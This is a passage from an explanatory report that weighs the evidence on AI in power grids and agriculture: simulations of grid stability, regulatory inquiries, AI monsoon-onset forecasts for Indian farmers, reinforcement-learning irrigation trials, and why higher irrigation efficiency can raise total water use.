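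Most other operating results come from companies' accounts of their own projects. The IEA's *Casebook on AI in Energy* (2026), prepared with the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, presents 15 cases selected from 72 proposals. One case is solar forecasting that reduces the penalties large solar plants pay. A committee screened the proposals, but it relied on information from the participants, who are solely responsible for the accuracy of their figures, according to a disclaimer.

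Fires started by the equipment of the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric are down 65 per cent from the 2018–2020 average, according to a report by the software vendor KYRO AI, as described by Asianet Newsable. The utility uses AI to monitor fire conditions, but the figure covers all its fire-prevention work, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

The largest figures come from a scenario in which the IEA estimates that AI could unlock up to 175 gigawatts (GW) of extra transmission capacity in existing lines. The IEA also estimates that AI could save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 in the operation and maintenance of power plants, through avoided fuel and lower costs. The second figure does not include savings from running the grid.

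Both figures come from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, which scales up the results of real case studies of existing applications and allows for regional differences in digital infrastructure. The scenario assumes away many of today's barriers, which include unfavourable regulation, missing data and a shortage of skills. If the case studies overstate their savings, as many building trials do, the total will be too high as well. In addition, extra line capacity saves money only when the line is full. In the example, one more megawatt of capacity on the cheap plant's line saves $90 an hour when the city needs 150 MW, but nothing when it needs 100 MW, because the cheap plant can then supply the whole city within the existing limit.

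### One cold week in Europe

Simulation lets researchers compare a grid with and without AI under the same conditions. van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, did this for RAND, a US research organisation. They used PyPSA, an open model of power systems. As RAND describes in a later article, the team modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid, and tried three applications:

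- Load reduction adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings so that they use less energy. It cut average costs by about 10 per cent and more than doubled energy reserves.
- Load shifting moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by running a washing machine in the evening. It had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand.
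- Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

The two applications that helped are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side was effective, though they say their approach may explain this. They also found that combining applications doesn't necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

The result for load reduction is plausible, because in a week when nearly every plant is running, a modest fall in demand lets the operator turn off the most expensive ones. But this kind of model can't test whether AI reduces a building's demand, because the researchers have to supply that reduction as an input. The model then calculates the effects on plants and prices. The field trials in large commercial buildings give some support for the input. The 10 per cent figure is for one difficult week, and it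 would probably be smaller in a mild one, when the plants that could be turned off are cheaper.

### When many operators use AI

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, by another RAND team (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), examines what happens as AI spreads among the companies on a grid. The team adapted a published model of power-generating companies and "load aggregators", which buy power for groups of consumers. Each company cares about its own costs or revenue, and all of them face a heavy penalty when total supply and demand differ. The model leaves out strategic bidding to raise prices.

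At each step the program picks one company at random and lets it change how much it produces or consumes. The company usually chooses the option with the best payoff but sometimes picks a worse one. Its probability of choosing option a is

exp(T × u(a)) / the sum of exp(T × u) over all its options,

where u is the payoff and T sets how strongly it favours better options. With T = 1 and only two options, one worth 5 less than the other, a company would pick the worse one about 0.7 per cent of the time, or seven times in 1,000 turns.

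The researchers represented AI by four abilities and tested each separately. The first made companies with AI act more often, the second made them lose their communications less often, and the third made them more likely to pick the best option. None of these three abilities did any harm. The fourth let a company with AI choose from every possible option, while a company without it could choose only options close to its current setting. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption.

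With one AI user of each kind, the grid's total payoff rose slowly towards the best attainable level, which was close to zero on the model's scale. With a few more, it reached that level faster and mostly stayed there. As the number increased to ten or twelve of each kind, the payoff rose faster still, but in more and more runs it then fell to a far lower level, around −4.5 million, and didn't recover.

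The cause is that a company that can move anywhere occasionally makes a mistake, which can be very large. The next company to act may be unable to correct it because that company is of the wrong kind, has too little room to move, or makes a mistake of its own. Companies without AI make only small mistakes, which others can easily offset. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the companies without AI steadied the system. RAND's own article instead describes them as struggling to respond to the unexpected moves of companies that have AI.

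The problem can persist even when every company has AI. In the original model, every company could choose from the full range of options, the same ability the team gave to AI users. When the researchers ran that version, most of the runs that slipped from the best level also ended at the low one. Limiting how far AI users could move from their current setting in one step prevented the collapse. The total then settled at about −970,000, much better than the low level but worse than the roughly −15,000 that the grid reached with few AI users.

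This is weak evidence about real grids. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. Their own model has no overloaded lines or spreading failures. It also has no central operator who could tell several companies to correct an error together, and the researchers suggest that such an authority might undo the damage. The paper does show how individually capable programs can make a shared system less stable. Energy Systems Catapult's *AI risks for energy networks*, a British study based on interviews and desk research, similarly warns that algorithms with conflicting objectives could make a network oscillate, and that an error in one could set off a feedback loop that ends in a widespread failure.

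### What utilities do with AI, and what regulators know

In late 2026, utilities use AI for many tasks besides setting the output of power plants. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage trees near its lines. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for large new customers. Mistakes in most of these tasks have less immediate effects than a wrong instruction to a power plant, but a missed fault or an optimistic capacity estimate can still cause an outage later.

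It is often hard to check what such a system did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. If it is right, a utility investigating an outage may be unable to tell whether the system had bad data, made a bad recommendation, or gave good advice that someone ignored.

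New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, began an inquiry on 17 September 2026. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to submit a complete list of their uses of AI and their policies and procedures for using it. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities will have to report twice a year. The commission accepts that some uses may benefit New Yorkers overall, but its concerns include invented output, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and what it calls functional brittleness. It will compare the utilities' procedures with common frameworks for governing AI. The order doesn't limit what an AI system may control, but the commission plans to use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

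In October, Connecticut's attorney general and its consumer counsel, who represents utility customers, asked their state's regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, its outside suppliers and the level of human oversight. The attorney general's office knew that utilities were using AI but could not tell from public information how widely. RAND's 2024 study recommended that energy companies tell regulators about their plans and that regulators set up environments for testing AI before it is used on the grid.

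### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe a safety component as a system that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as one that monitors water pressure.

The maker of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and it must log events automatically. The company that uses it must keep those logs for at least six months. The logs would partly address the complaint that utilities can't reconstruct what their systems did, though people can't always tell from a log of inputs and outputs why a neural network gave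 a particular answer.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists directly, including energy and water supply, and the later one applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

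The Act's duties for these systems concern safe operation far more than the operator's profit motive. A program that helps keep a transformer from overheating could well count as a safety component. An autobidder that earns more for a battery's owner by pushing up the price of electricity would probably fall outside that category because it endangers no equipment, so electricity market rules would have to control it.

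## Forecasts, advice and automatic control in farming

Farmers who rely on rain have to decide when to sow before they know the weather. Roughly half of India's cultivated land has no irrigation, and the crucial date for farmers there is the start of the summer monsoon. Sowing just as the steady rains begin gives the crop a long growing season, but a farmer who sows after a few early showers may lose the seed if a dry spell follows.

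In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the rains would start in their area. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the messages. It combines two AI weather models with more than a century of rain-gauge records. Until then, farmers had little information about when the rains would reach them. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, weeks ahead, but that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere. Its forecasts of the monsoon's progress across the country extend only one to three days ahead.

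### Building the forecast

The researchers first defined onset in a way that matters to crops. It was the first day of a five-day wet spell that is heavy enough by local standards, provided that no ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days. In focus groups, farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the researchers also ignored wet spells before the monsoon reached Kerala.

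They also needed a baseline. Forecasters usually compare a new model with climatology, the record of past dates at the same place. This record becomes misleading late in the season. In one area at about 18° north, it gives a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But if they haven't started by 26 June, all the earlier dates are ruled out, and any farmer can see that. The chance should then be

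P(next week, given no onset yet) = P(next week) / P(after 26 June).

The result for this area is 42 per cent, which implies that, based on the record, the chance of the rains starting at any time after 26 June was about 21 per cent (0.09 / 0.42).

Aitken and colleagues call this updated record the evolving-expectations model. It approximates what a farmer who knows the local history would expect without any forecast.

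The choice of baseline strongly affects how good a forecast looks. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the rains came, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the true chance is 42 per cent, a forecaster who always says 9 per cent scores 0.35 on average for that week, and one who says 42 per cent scores 0.24. Switching from 9 to 42 per cent therefore improves the score by 31 per cent without using a weather model.

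The AI models were Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS, which learns entirely from data. NeuralGCM's probabilities were overconfident, and even after the researchers corrected them, the evolving-expectations model did better on some measures at longer lead times. The dry-spell condition is one difficulty, because to tell whether the rains will start for good in 15 days, a model has to forecast rain for 45 days, which current AI models can't do with any skill.

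So the researchers blended the sources. For each area, roughly 200 kilometres across, the blend estimates the chance of onset in each of the next four weeks or later. It does this with a regression of the form

log [P(onset in week j) / P(onset after week 4)] = a weighted sum of the inputs.

The inputs include the evolving-expectations probability for each week, and the wettest five days and driest ten days in each AI forecast. Some weights apply to products of these inputs, so a predicted wet spell counts for more at a time of year when wet spells usually last. The weights also differ by week, so the AI models can count most in the near weeks and the historical record can count most in the later ones.

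The researchers tested the blend on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 25 per cent better than plain climatology's and 15 per cent better than the evolving-expectations model's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for all four weeks. Over the four weeks together, the blend beat climatology by 5 to 10 per cent on the Brier score and by 20 to 25 per cent on a related score that penalises a forecast less for missing by one week than by three. On data from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller, and the advantage over the evolving-expectations model lasted only three weeks.

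These gains are useful but not enormous. They may be slightly overstated, because the AI models had trained on weather from many of the test years and the researchers chose the models partly for doing well in those years. The researchers think both biases are small.

The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the team uploaded its forecasts to a public archive as it made them. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. The blend predicted the dry period and scored about 20 per cent better than climatology. Most of this unusually large margin came from climatology's poor performance in an unusual year, since the blend was about as accurate as in a typical one. The results from different areas were also not independent, because they all came from one season with one stall. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts,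 the rains began before the first message went out.

### Probabilities instead of instructions

The ministry did not tell farmers when to sow. Aitken and colleagues argue against doing so because the right date depends on things the forecaster can't see, such as a farmer's land, savings, irrigation and other income.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a dry spell will follow the first rains. Two farmers would each gain 10 by sowing now if the rain continues. If it stops, the first, who has a salary in the family, loses 10, while the second has to borrow to buy new seed and loses 40. Sowing pays on average when the chance of a dry spell is below

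gain / (gain + loss),

which is 50 per cent for the first farmer and 20 per cent for the second. At 30 per cent the first gains 4 on average by sowing and the second loses 5. An instruction to sow would therefore hurt the second farmer, and an instruction to wait would hurt the first. A forecast of 30 per cent lets both choose correctly.

If a forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, every farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no message made from them. This general result, a version of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, assumes that farmers understand the probabilities, which depends heavily on wording. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD) led the design of the messages, using focus groups and comparing different versions.

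A forecast can leave farmers worse off if they take it at face value, as when someone who rightly expected a 42 per cent chance of rain adopts an official figure of 9 per cent. The team therefore made it a rule to send out only forecasts that beat the evolving-expectations model. At lead times beyond one week, the AI models alone did not meet that standard.

### Trials of forecasts in general

The best evidence that farmers benefit from monsoon forecasts comes from an earlier experiment with a different forecast. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, published by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes this experiment in 250 villages in the southern Indian state of Telangana. The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to receive an offer of crop insurance and 100 to receive neither. These groups contained 497,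 248 and 495 households respectively.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the expected onset of the monsoon. It predicted onset between 11 and 19 June and warned of a dry spell afterwards. The researchers asked farmers in early May when they expected the monsoon, asked again a few weeks later, and returned after the harvest to record what the farmers had planted and earned.

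Farmers who received the forecast expected the monsoon to start 27 per cent closer to the forecast date than farmers in the comparison villages did. A late monsoon shortens the growing season, so farmers who had expected an earlier start than the forecast planted less, and those who had expected a later start planted more. Farmers who had already expected the forecast date did not change how much land they planted or which crops they grew.

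| Effect of the forecast | Monsoon later than the farmer expected | Monsoon earlier than the farmer expected |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | +21% |
| Farm output | −22% | +57% |
| Farm profit | −$341 | +$493 |
| Non-farm business activity | +42% | −35% |

The land figures are the most reliable, because severe floods disrupted the harvest and the estimates for output and profit are imprecise. Across everyone who got the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent and a welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small improvement.

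The farmers in the first column earned less from their land but put more effort into other businesses, so their lower farm earnings do not necessarily mean the forecast failed. Aitken and colleagues argue more generally that profits are a poor test of a forecast. A cautious farmer may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in an ordinary year and be better off for the protection. A one-season trial also covers only one weather outcome. If a forecast correctly gives an 80 per cent chance of flood and no flood comes, the trial measures the cost of the precautions and none of the benefit, however many farmers take part.

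One proposal is to measure whether farmers change their decisions in response to a forecast. The number who do is a lower bound on the number who benefit, under assumptions that include a well-calibrated forecast that already contains what farmers know. Without those assumptions the test fails, because a persuasive but wrong forecast also changes decisions. In Telangana the forecast turned out to be extremely accurate. But back-testing suggests that it would have been right in about 73 per cent of the past fifty years, and in the other years it could have moved the same farmers' decisions in the wrong direction.

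The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reviews six randomised trials of weather forecasts, including the one in Telangana. Farmers changed their behaviour in five of them. In Pakistan, for example, they were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was forecast. The exception was a trial in Maharashtra, India, where farmers may have overlooked the forecasts because they arrived among up to a hundred messages a month about prices and crops. Four trials estimated the benefit in money and found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer.

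Forecasts may help farmers more when they come with farming advice. In the eastern state of Odisha, a digital advisory service raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas that had too much rain. The result doesn't show whether the advice or the weather information produced the gain, and the commission lists how to combine the two as a topic for future research.

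The trials support the claim that farmers use accurate, timely forecasts, whatever produces them. This isn't evidence about AI itself, but AI matters because it makes such forecasts cheaper and, in the Indian case, available further ahead.

### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

There is much less published evidence about the effects of the 2025 messages. The government surveyed farmers in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by telephone. According to *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, 31 to 52 per cent said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. Without a comparison with similar farmers who received no message, these figures can't show how many farmers changed their decisions because of the programme. Farmers adjust their sowing to the weather every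 year, and people who receive a free service may be inclined to tell its provider that it helped.

Farmers in a 2024 pilot gave even better ratings. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90 per cent of those surveyed called the information useful for planting decisions. They had received IMD's seasonal rainfall forecasts or the Potsdam onset forecast, not the AI blend, so their ratings don't measure how useful the blend is.

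Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped to lead the project, said that AI weather forecasts likely generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government invests, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. The Innovation Commission puts the cost at about 2.7 cents per farmer, including the work on the forecast and the messages. At that cost, a return of 100 to 1 requires an average gain of only $2.70 per farmer. If each farmer who benefited gained $5, the lowest gain in the earlier trials, a little over half of the recipients would have to benefit.

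That is plausible, but it extrapolates from small trials to tens of millions of people. The decision theory behind the programme assumes that one farmer's choices don't affect another's income. This is reasonable for a few hundred households, but if millions of farmers respond to the same good news by planting the same cash crop, its price may fall, and a trial in 100 villages would not detect that. People involved in the programme also produced much of the evidence for it. Amir Jina of the University of Chicago is an author of both the Telangana trial and the 2025 forecasting paper, and the commission's secretariat is based at a laboratory there that worked on the programme. A randomised trial of the AI messages by an outside team would provide better evidence than another survey.

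In 2026 IMD launched its own AI-based onset forecast. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory. It is much more local than the 2025 forecast and gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead, updated every Wednesday. The minister who launched it put its error at four days. A single figure can't describe the error of forecasts for both next week and next month, so farmers would need the error at each lead time.

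Down To Earth's *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (2026) reports that June rainfall was about 40 per cent below normal and that by 10 July farmers had sown 16 per cent less land than a year earlier. IMD had forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. The Kerala forecast is separate from the block-level system, so its error doesn't count against that system. The dry June would have delayed sowing anyway, so the fall in sowing doesn't show that farmers followed the new forecasts. Judging the system would require comparing its weekly probabilities with the rain that fell in each block and with what the evolving-expectations model would have given.

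### Letting a program irrigate

Farmers sow once or twice a year and have time to think about it. Irrigation may need a decision every night for each part of an orchard, so there is more to gain from automating it. Google's operators found it too much work to implement frequent cooling recommendations by hand, and a grower would probably feel the same about nightly watering advice. But automatic control requires somebody to specify in advance how much risk to accept, a choice the monsoon programme left to each farmer.

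*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) tested a reinforcement learning (RL) controller on almond trees in California. Every night at 11 o'clock, the controller reads the soil moisture and the weather forecast and decides how long to run each sprinkler. The aim is to use little water while keeping the soil wet enough for the trees, but not so wet that their roots lack oxygen.

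Learning by trial and error in a real orchard would have taken 384 years, because each day allows only one decision. Ding therefore trained the controller on ten years of weather records in a simulator fitted to two months of soil measurements. A safety check predicts the next day's soil moisture before each watering. If the chosen amount would leave the soil too dry, the system uses a standard method that replaces the water lost since the previous day, as estimated from the weather.

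The field test lasted 15 days and used six young trees in two raised beds, two for each of three methods. The RL controller used 9.52 per cent less water than the standard weather-based method, and 3.79 per cent less than a method that waters when soil sensor readings fall below a set level. It also kept soil moisture above the lower limit throughout, which the sensor-based method did not. On two windy days the safety check rejected the RL controller's choice and the standard method took over.

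Each method had only two trees, so a difference of a few per cent could easily come from variation in the trees or the soil. Ding did not measure yield and used soil moisture as a proxy for the trees' health and output. Almonds take months to ripen, so a 15-day test could not show whether the drier soil affected the crop.

Soil also stores water, much as the walls of a building store heat. In Ding's beds the soil held 7.08 inches of water at the top of the band and 4.72 at the bottom, a difference of 2.36. At a loss of 0.12 to 0.20 inches a day, within the range Ding cites for almond trees, a tree would lose 1.8 to 3.0 inches in 15 days. A controller could therefore meet much of the trees' demand by letting the soil dry from the top of the band to the bottom. A 9.5 per cent saving is only about 0.2 to 0.3 inches, so a small difference in final soil moisture could account for all of it. Ding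 also simulated a whole growing season, in which storage matters much less, and found a similar saving of 10.21 per cent, but a simulated result can't reveal errors in the simulator.

The reward has a flaw of its own. For each tree, the published formula subtracts

- 3 × water applied, if the soil ends up within the band,
- 10 × shortfall + 1 × water applied, if it ends up below the band,

with a separate penalty for soil that is too wet. Suppose 0.15 inches of water keeps a tree just inside the band. The penalty is 0.45. If the controller applies 0.14 inches and the soil ends up 0.01 inches below the band, the penalty is only 0.24. The formula thus gives a better score for leaving the tree slightly too dry, because water counts for less once the soil is below the limit.

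In the simulated season, the controller left the soil too dry on 21 days without its safety check and on no days with it. Ding attributes the dry days to weather unlike that in the training data. The formula may also have contributed. Either way, the safety check protected the trees better than the penalty did.

Ding estimates that a $295 sensor unit would pay for itself in half a month by saving $648 of water a month on six acres. This calculation assigns one unit to about 600 trees, but in the field test every tree had its own. It also leaves out the cost of collecting data and fitting a simulator for each new orchard, the kind of labour that made advanced heating controllers too expensive for most houses. The estimate counts water applied to the field, and applying less doesn't necessarily leave more in the river or aquifer.

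*Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (Saikai, Peake and Chenu, 2023) instead tests an RL controller trained to maximise profit, on simulated wheat at Goondiwindi in Australia. Each day the controller chose one of five amounts of water, from 0 to 40 mm, based on the crop's growth stage, leaf area, soil moisture at five depths and the season's total rain and irrigation so far. After training on weather from 1981 to 2010, it earned more than the region's usual rule in every year from 2011 to 2020, by up to 17 per cent.

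Ten years with different weather make a broader test than 15 days in one place, but the crop was simulated. A controller that maximizes profit also won't necessarily save water. If water is cheap and wheat is expensive, the most profitable plan may be to irrigate more.

### Spraying and fertiliser

Some farm machines use cameras and image recognition to spray herbicide only where they detect weeds. Other systems vary the amount of fertiliser across a field according to soil data or images of the crop. The amount of herbicide or fertiliser saved is the easiest result to measure, but it can be a poor guide to whether the farmer benefits.

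In a hypothetical field, herbicide for spraying everything costs $60 a hectare and the crop sells for $1,500 a hectare. A targeted sprayer halves the herbicide used, saving $30. If the equipment costs $20 a hectare and the weeds it misses reduce the yield by 1 per cent, or $15, the farmer is $5 a hectare worse off. If the yield doesn't fall, the farmer gains $10. When a trial reports only a 50 per cent saving in herbicide, readers can't tell whether the farmer gained or lost money. The percentage saved also depends heavily on the field, because a sprayer that skips bare ground saves most where there are few weeds.

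Missed weeds drop seed, so some of the damage may appear only in later years. The effect of cutting fertiliser can also be delayed, because a crop may use nitrogen left in the soil from earlier seasons and lose no yield for a year. A convincing trial would therefore assign plots to each method at random, keep them on it for several seasons, and record yields, soil nitrogen and all costs. Who writes the recommendations also matters, because a company that sells fertiliser may have little to gain from advising farmers to use less.

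## Why higher efficiency may not reduce total use

Irrigation accounts for about 70 per cent of the water people extract worldwide, and governments spend billions of dollars a year subsidising more efficient equipment, partly to free water for cities and wildlife. Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, argue that higher efficiency rarely reduces the amount of water a region consumes. This is partly because water that one field loses often flows back to a river or aquifer where somebody else uses it. Farmers also change what they grow and how much once their water goes further.

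### Water taken and water used up

Use per unit of output is the water a farm needs for each tonne of crop. Withdrawal is all the water the farm takes from the river or aquifer. Consumptive use is the part of the withdrawal that evaporates or ends up in the crop and so doesn't return to the river or aquifer.

Suppose a farm withdraws 100 units of water from a river. Its crop consumes 60 and the other 40 drain back. The farmer then installs better irrigation and withdraws only 80 units, but the crop now consumes 85 per cent of that, or 68 units. If each unit consumed produces a tonne of crop, the harvest rises from 60 to 68 tonnes, while the water returning to the river falls from 40 units to 12.

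| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal per tonne | 1.67 | 1.18 | −29% |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Return flow | 40 | 12 | −70% |
| Consumptive use | 60 | 68 | +13% |

The farmer would harvest more, and the meter on the farm's pump would show a saving of 20 units. But the river below the farm would carry 8 units less than before, leaving less water for people downstream.

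The result depends on where the return flow goes. If the 40 units had drained into the sea or salty groundwater, nobody could have reused them, and the upgrade would have saved 20 units. If a share s of the return flow is reusable, the basin loses 100 − 40s units before the upgrade and 80 − 12s after it. The upgrade therefore increases the basin's loss only if s is above about 71 per cent.

Better irrigation can also save water that would evaporate from wet soil without benefiting anyone. Grafton and colleagues give typical figures for surface irrigation, where water runs across the field, and drip irrigation, where pipes deliver it to the roots. With surface irrigation, 50 per cent of the water benefits the crop, 20 per cent evaporates from the soil and 30 per cent returns to the basin. With drip, the shares are 90, 5 and 5 per cent. To give the crop the same 50 units, a drip system withdraws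 56 units instead of 100, and total consumption, including evaporation, falls from 70 to 53. The basin saves 17 units, well under half of the 44-unit fall in withdrawals that the pump meter would show. If the crop's consumption rose by about a third, the saving would disappear.

### When useful water becomes cheaper

Let η be the share of withdrawn water that reaches the crop, and p the cost of withdrawing one unit. A unit that reaches the crop then costs p/η. If p is $1, raising η from 0.60 to 0.85 cuts that cost from $1.67 to $1.18.

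How much more the farmer uses depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, then

consumption = A × (p/η)^(−ε), which varies as η^ε,

withdrawal = consumption / η, which varies as η^(ε−1),

where A is a constant that sets the size of the farm's demand. Starting from a withdrawal of 100 and consumption of 60, the same improvement in efficiency has these effects:

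| Elasticity ε | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 60 |
| 0.36 | 80 | 68 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 |
| 1.5 | 119 | 101 |

The farm in the first example had an elasticity ε of about 0.36. Withdrawals fall as long as ε is below 1, but consumption rises if farmers respond to higher efficiency at all. A region that records only withdrawals could therefore report falling water use for years while its river shrinks.

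The formulas assume that farmers pay by the unit, that the cost of withdrawing a unit, p, stays the same, that the crop consumes all the water that reaches it, and that the rest returns in usable form. These assumptions often fail. For example, a drip system may need higher pressure, which raises p. The elasticity also can't stay constant as water use grows, because a plant can use only so much water. Beyond that point, a farmer can use more only by irrigating more land or switching crops.

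The argument that higher efficiency will raise total water use has three premises: efficiency lowers the cost of useful water, farmers respond by using more, and nothing caps the total. For withdrawals to rise, the increase in use must also outweigh the water saved.

### Evidence from irrigated farms

In western Kansas, farmers pump from the High Plains Aquifer, and rain replaces only a small part of what they take. State and federal programmes paid up to 75 per cent of the cost of better irrigation equipment. *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2010) uses data on about 20,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005. During those years, many farmers fitted dropped nozzles to their centre pivots, which are long sprinkler arms that rotate around a fixed point. The nozzles hang just above the crop, so less water evaporates or blows away. The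 usual efficiency ratings are 70 per cent for flood irrigation, 85 per cent for an ordinary centre pivot and 90 per cent for one with dropped nozzles.

Raising irrigation efficiency from 85 to 90 per cent cuts the cost of useful water by less than 6 per cent, which alone would hardly change a farmer's plans. But centre pivots also let farmers irrigate sloping land and poorer soils where flood irrigation doesn't work, and more precise timing lets them grow more valuable crops.

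Pfeiffer and Lin found that, for a given choice of crops, plots with ordinary centre pivots used 15.4 acre-feet less water a year than flood-irrigated plots, and plots with dropped-nozzle pivots used 11 acre-feet less. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and the average well pumped 129 of them a year.) But farmers with either kind of pivot also planted about 26 more acres of corn, one of the area's most water-intensive crops. When the researchers included such changes, both kinds of pivot were associated with more pumping than flood irrigation.

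That comparison can't establish the cause, since farmers who want to grow corn may be the ones who buy the equipment. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used differences in the subsidy money each county received, assuming that the money affected crops and pumping only by leading farmers to install the nozzles. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the share of land with dropped nozzles raised extraction by 1.7 per cent, compared with the same increase in ordinary pivots.

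The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The paper's estimate for an average county is 8,800 acre-feet of extra pumping from 3,300 more acres with dropped nozzles, or 2.7 acre-feet per acre. That is about three times the total water an irrigated acre in such a county received.

Kansas farmers had a legal limit on how much water each could pump in a year. The state can lower the limits for farmers with the newest rights when water is scarce, but it had never done so. The limits were evidently high enough for total extraction to rise, and a farmer whose field needed less water could use the rest of the allowance elsewhere.

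Farmers in other countries responded similarly. Grafton and colleagues report that subsidised drip irrigation in Rajasthan, India, raised farm incomes, the irrigated area and the total water applied. In Morocco's Souss and Tensift basins, farmers who adopted drip irrigation planted trees more densely, irrigated more land and chose crops that need more water, and less water seeped back into aquifers that were already overused.

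Along the Snake River in Idaho, less water soaked into the ground as farmers used it more efficiently. This drop in return flow can alone explain much of the decline in the aquifer below, which has shrunk by about 30 per cent since the mid-1970s despite higher rainfall. These cases come from a short policy article that makes an argument, so they don't show how often the paradox occurs. Shi (2026), in *Agricultural water sustainability under threat from the water use efficiency paradox*, writes that nobody has yet quantified the paradox for how efficiently crops use water.

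Higher irrigation efficiency increases total water use only under some conditions. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Irrigation Efficiency Paradox From Farmers' Behaviors*, simulated the Hedong Irrigation District in Ningxia, China, by combining a model of farmers' decisions with one of water flow and crop growth. As efficiency rose, farmers used less water on rice and more on wheat and maize. The district's total use rose to a peak of 932 million cubic metres at an efficiency of 0.60, then declined. Without the model's limit on land, the peak came at 0.80 and was about 2 per cent higher.

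In the formula for withdrawal, such a peak would mean that ε had fallen below 1. Beyond that point, farmers still use more useful water as it gets cheaper, but not enough to cancel the whole saving. So with the land limit in place, new equipment would reduce total use in a district that starts at an efficiency of 0.65, while one that starts at 0.45 would probably use more at first. The peak comes earlier in drier conditions and later in wetter ones. These results come from a simulation of one district and depend on how well the simulated farmers resemble real ones.

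Peterson and Ding's earlier model of corn growing in western Kansas also predicted that efficient systems would reduce water use. Pfeiffer and Lin object that the model left out farmers switching crops and irrigating more land, the responses that increased water use in their own data.

The measured cases involve nozzles, pipes and sprinkler arms, not AI. The argument applies to irrigation software to the extent that the software makes useful water cheaper, but nobody has tested this. The 15-day almond trial compared the water applied to the trees, so it couldn't detect a change in return flow or in what a farmer would plant next.

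### Rebound in energy use

Water that runs off a field can often be recovered, but heat lost from an inefficient engine or power station escapes to the atmosphere, as three members of Grafton's team note in Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*. Because wasted energy has no return flow, the relevant formula for energy is the one for withdrawal, η^(ε−1), and total use rises only if ε is above 1.

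Rebound is the share of an expected energy saving that is lost because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. If a more efficient heater should cut a household's energy use by 10 per cent, but use falls by only 7 per cent because the household keeps its rooms warmer, the rebound is 30 per cent. For small improvements, the rebound equals ε, the price elasticity of demand for the service, expressed as a positive number.

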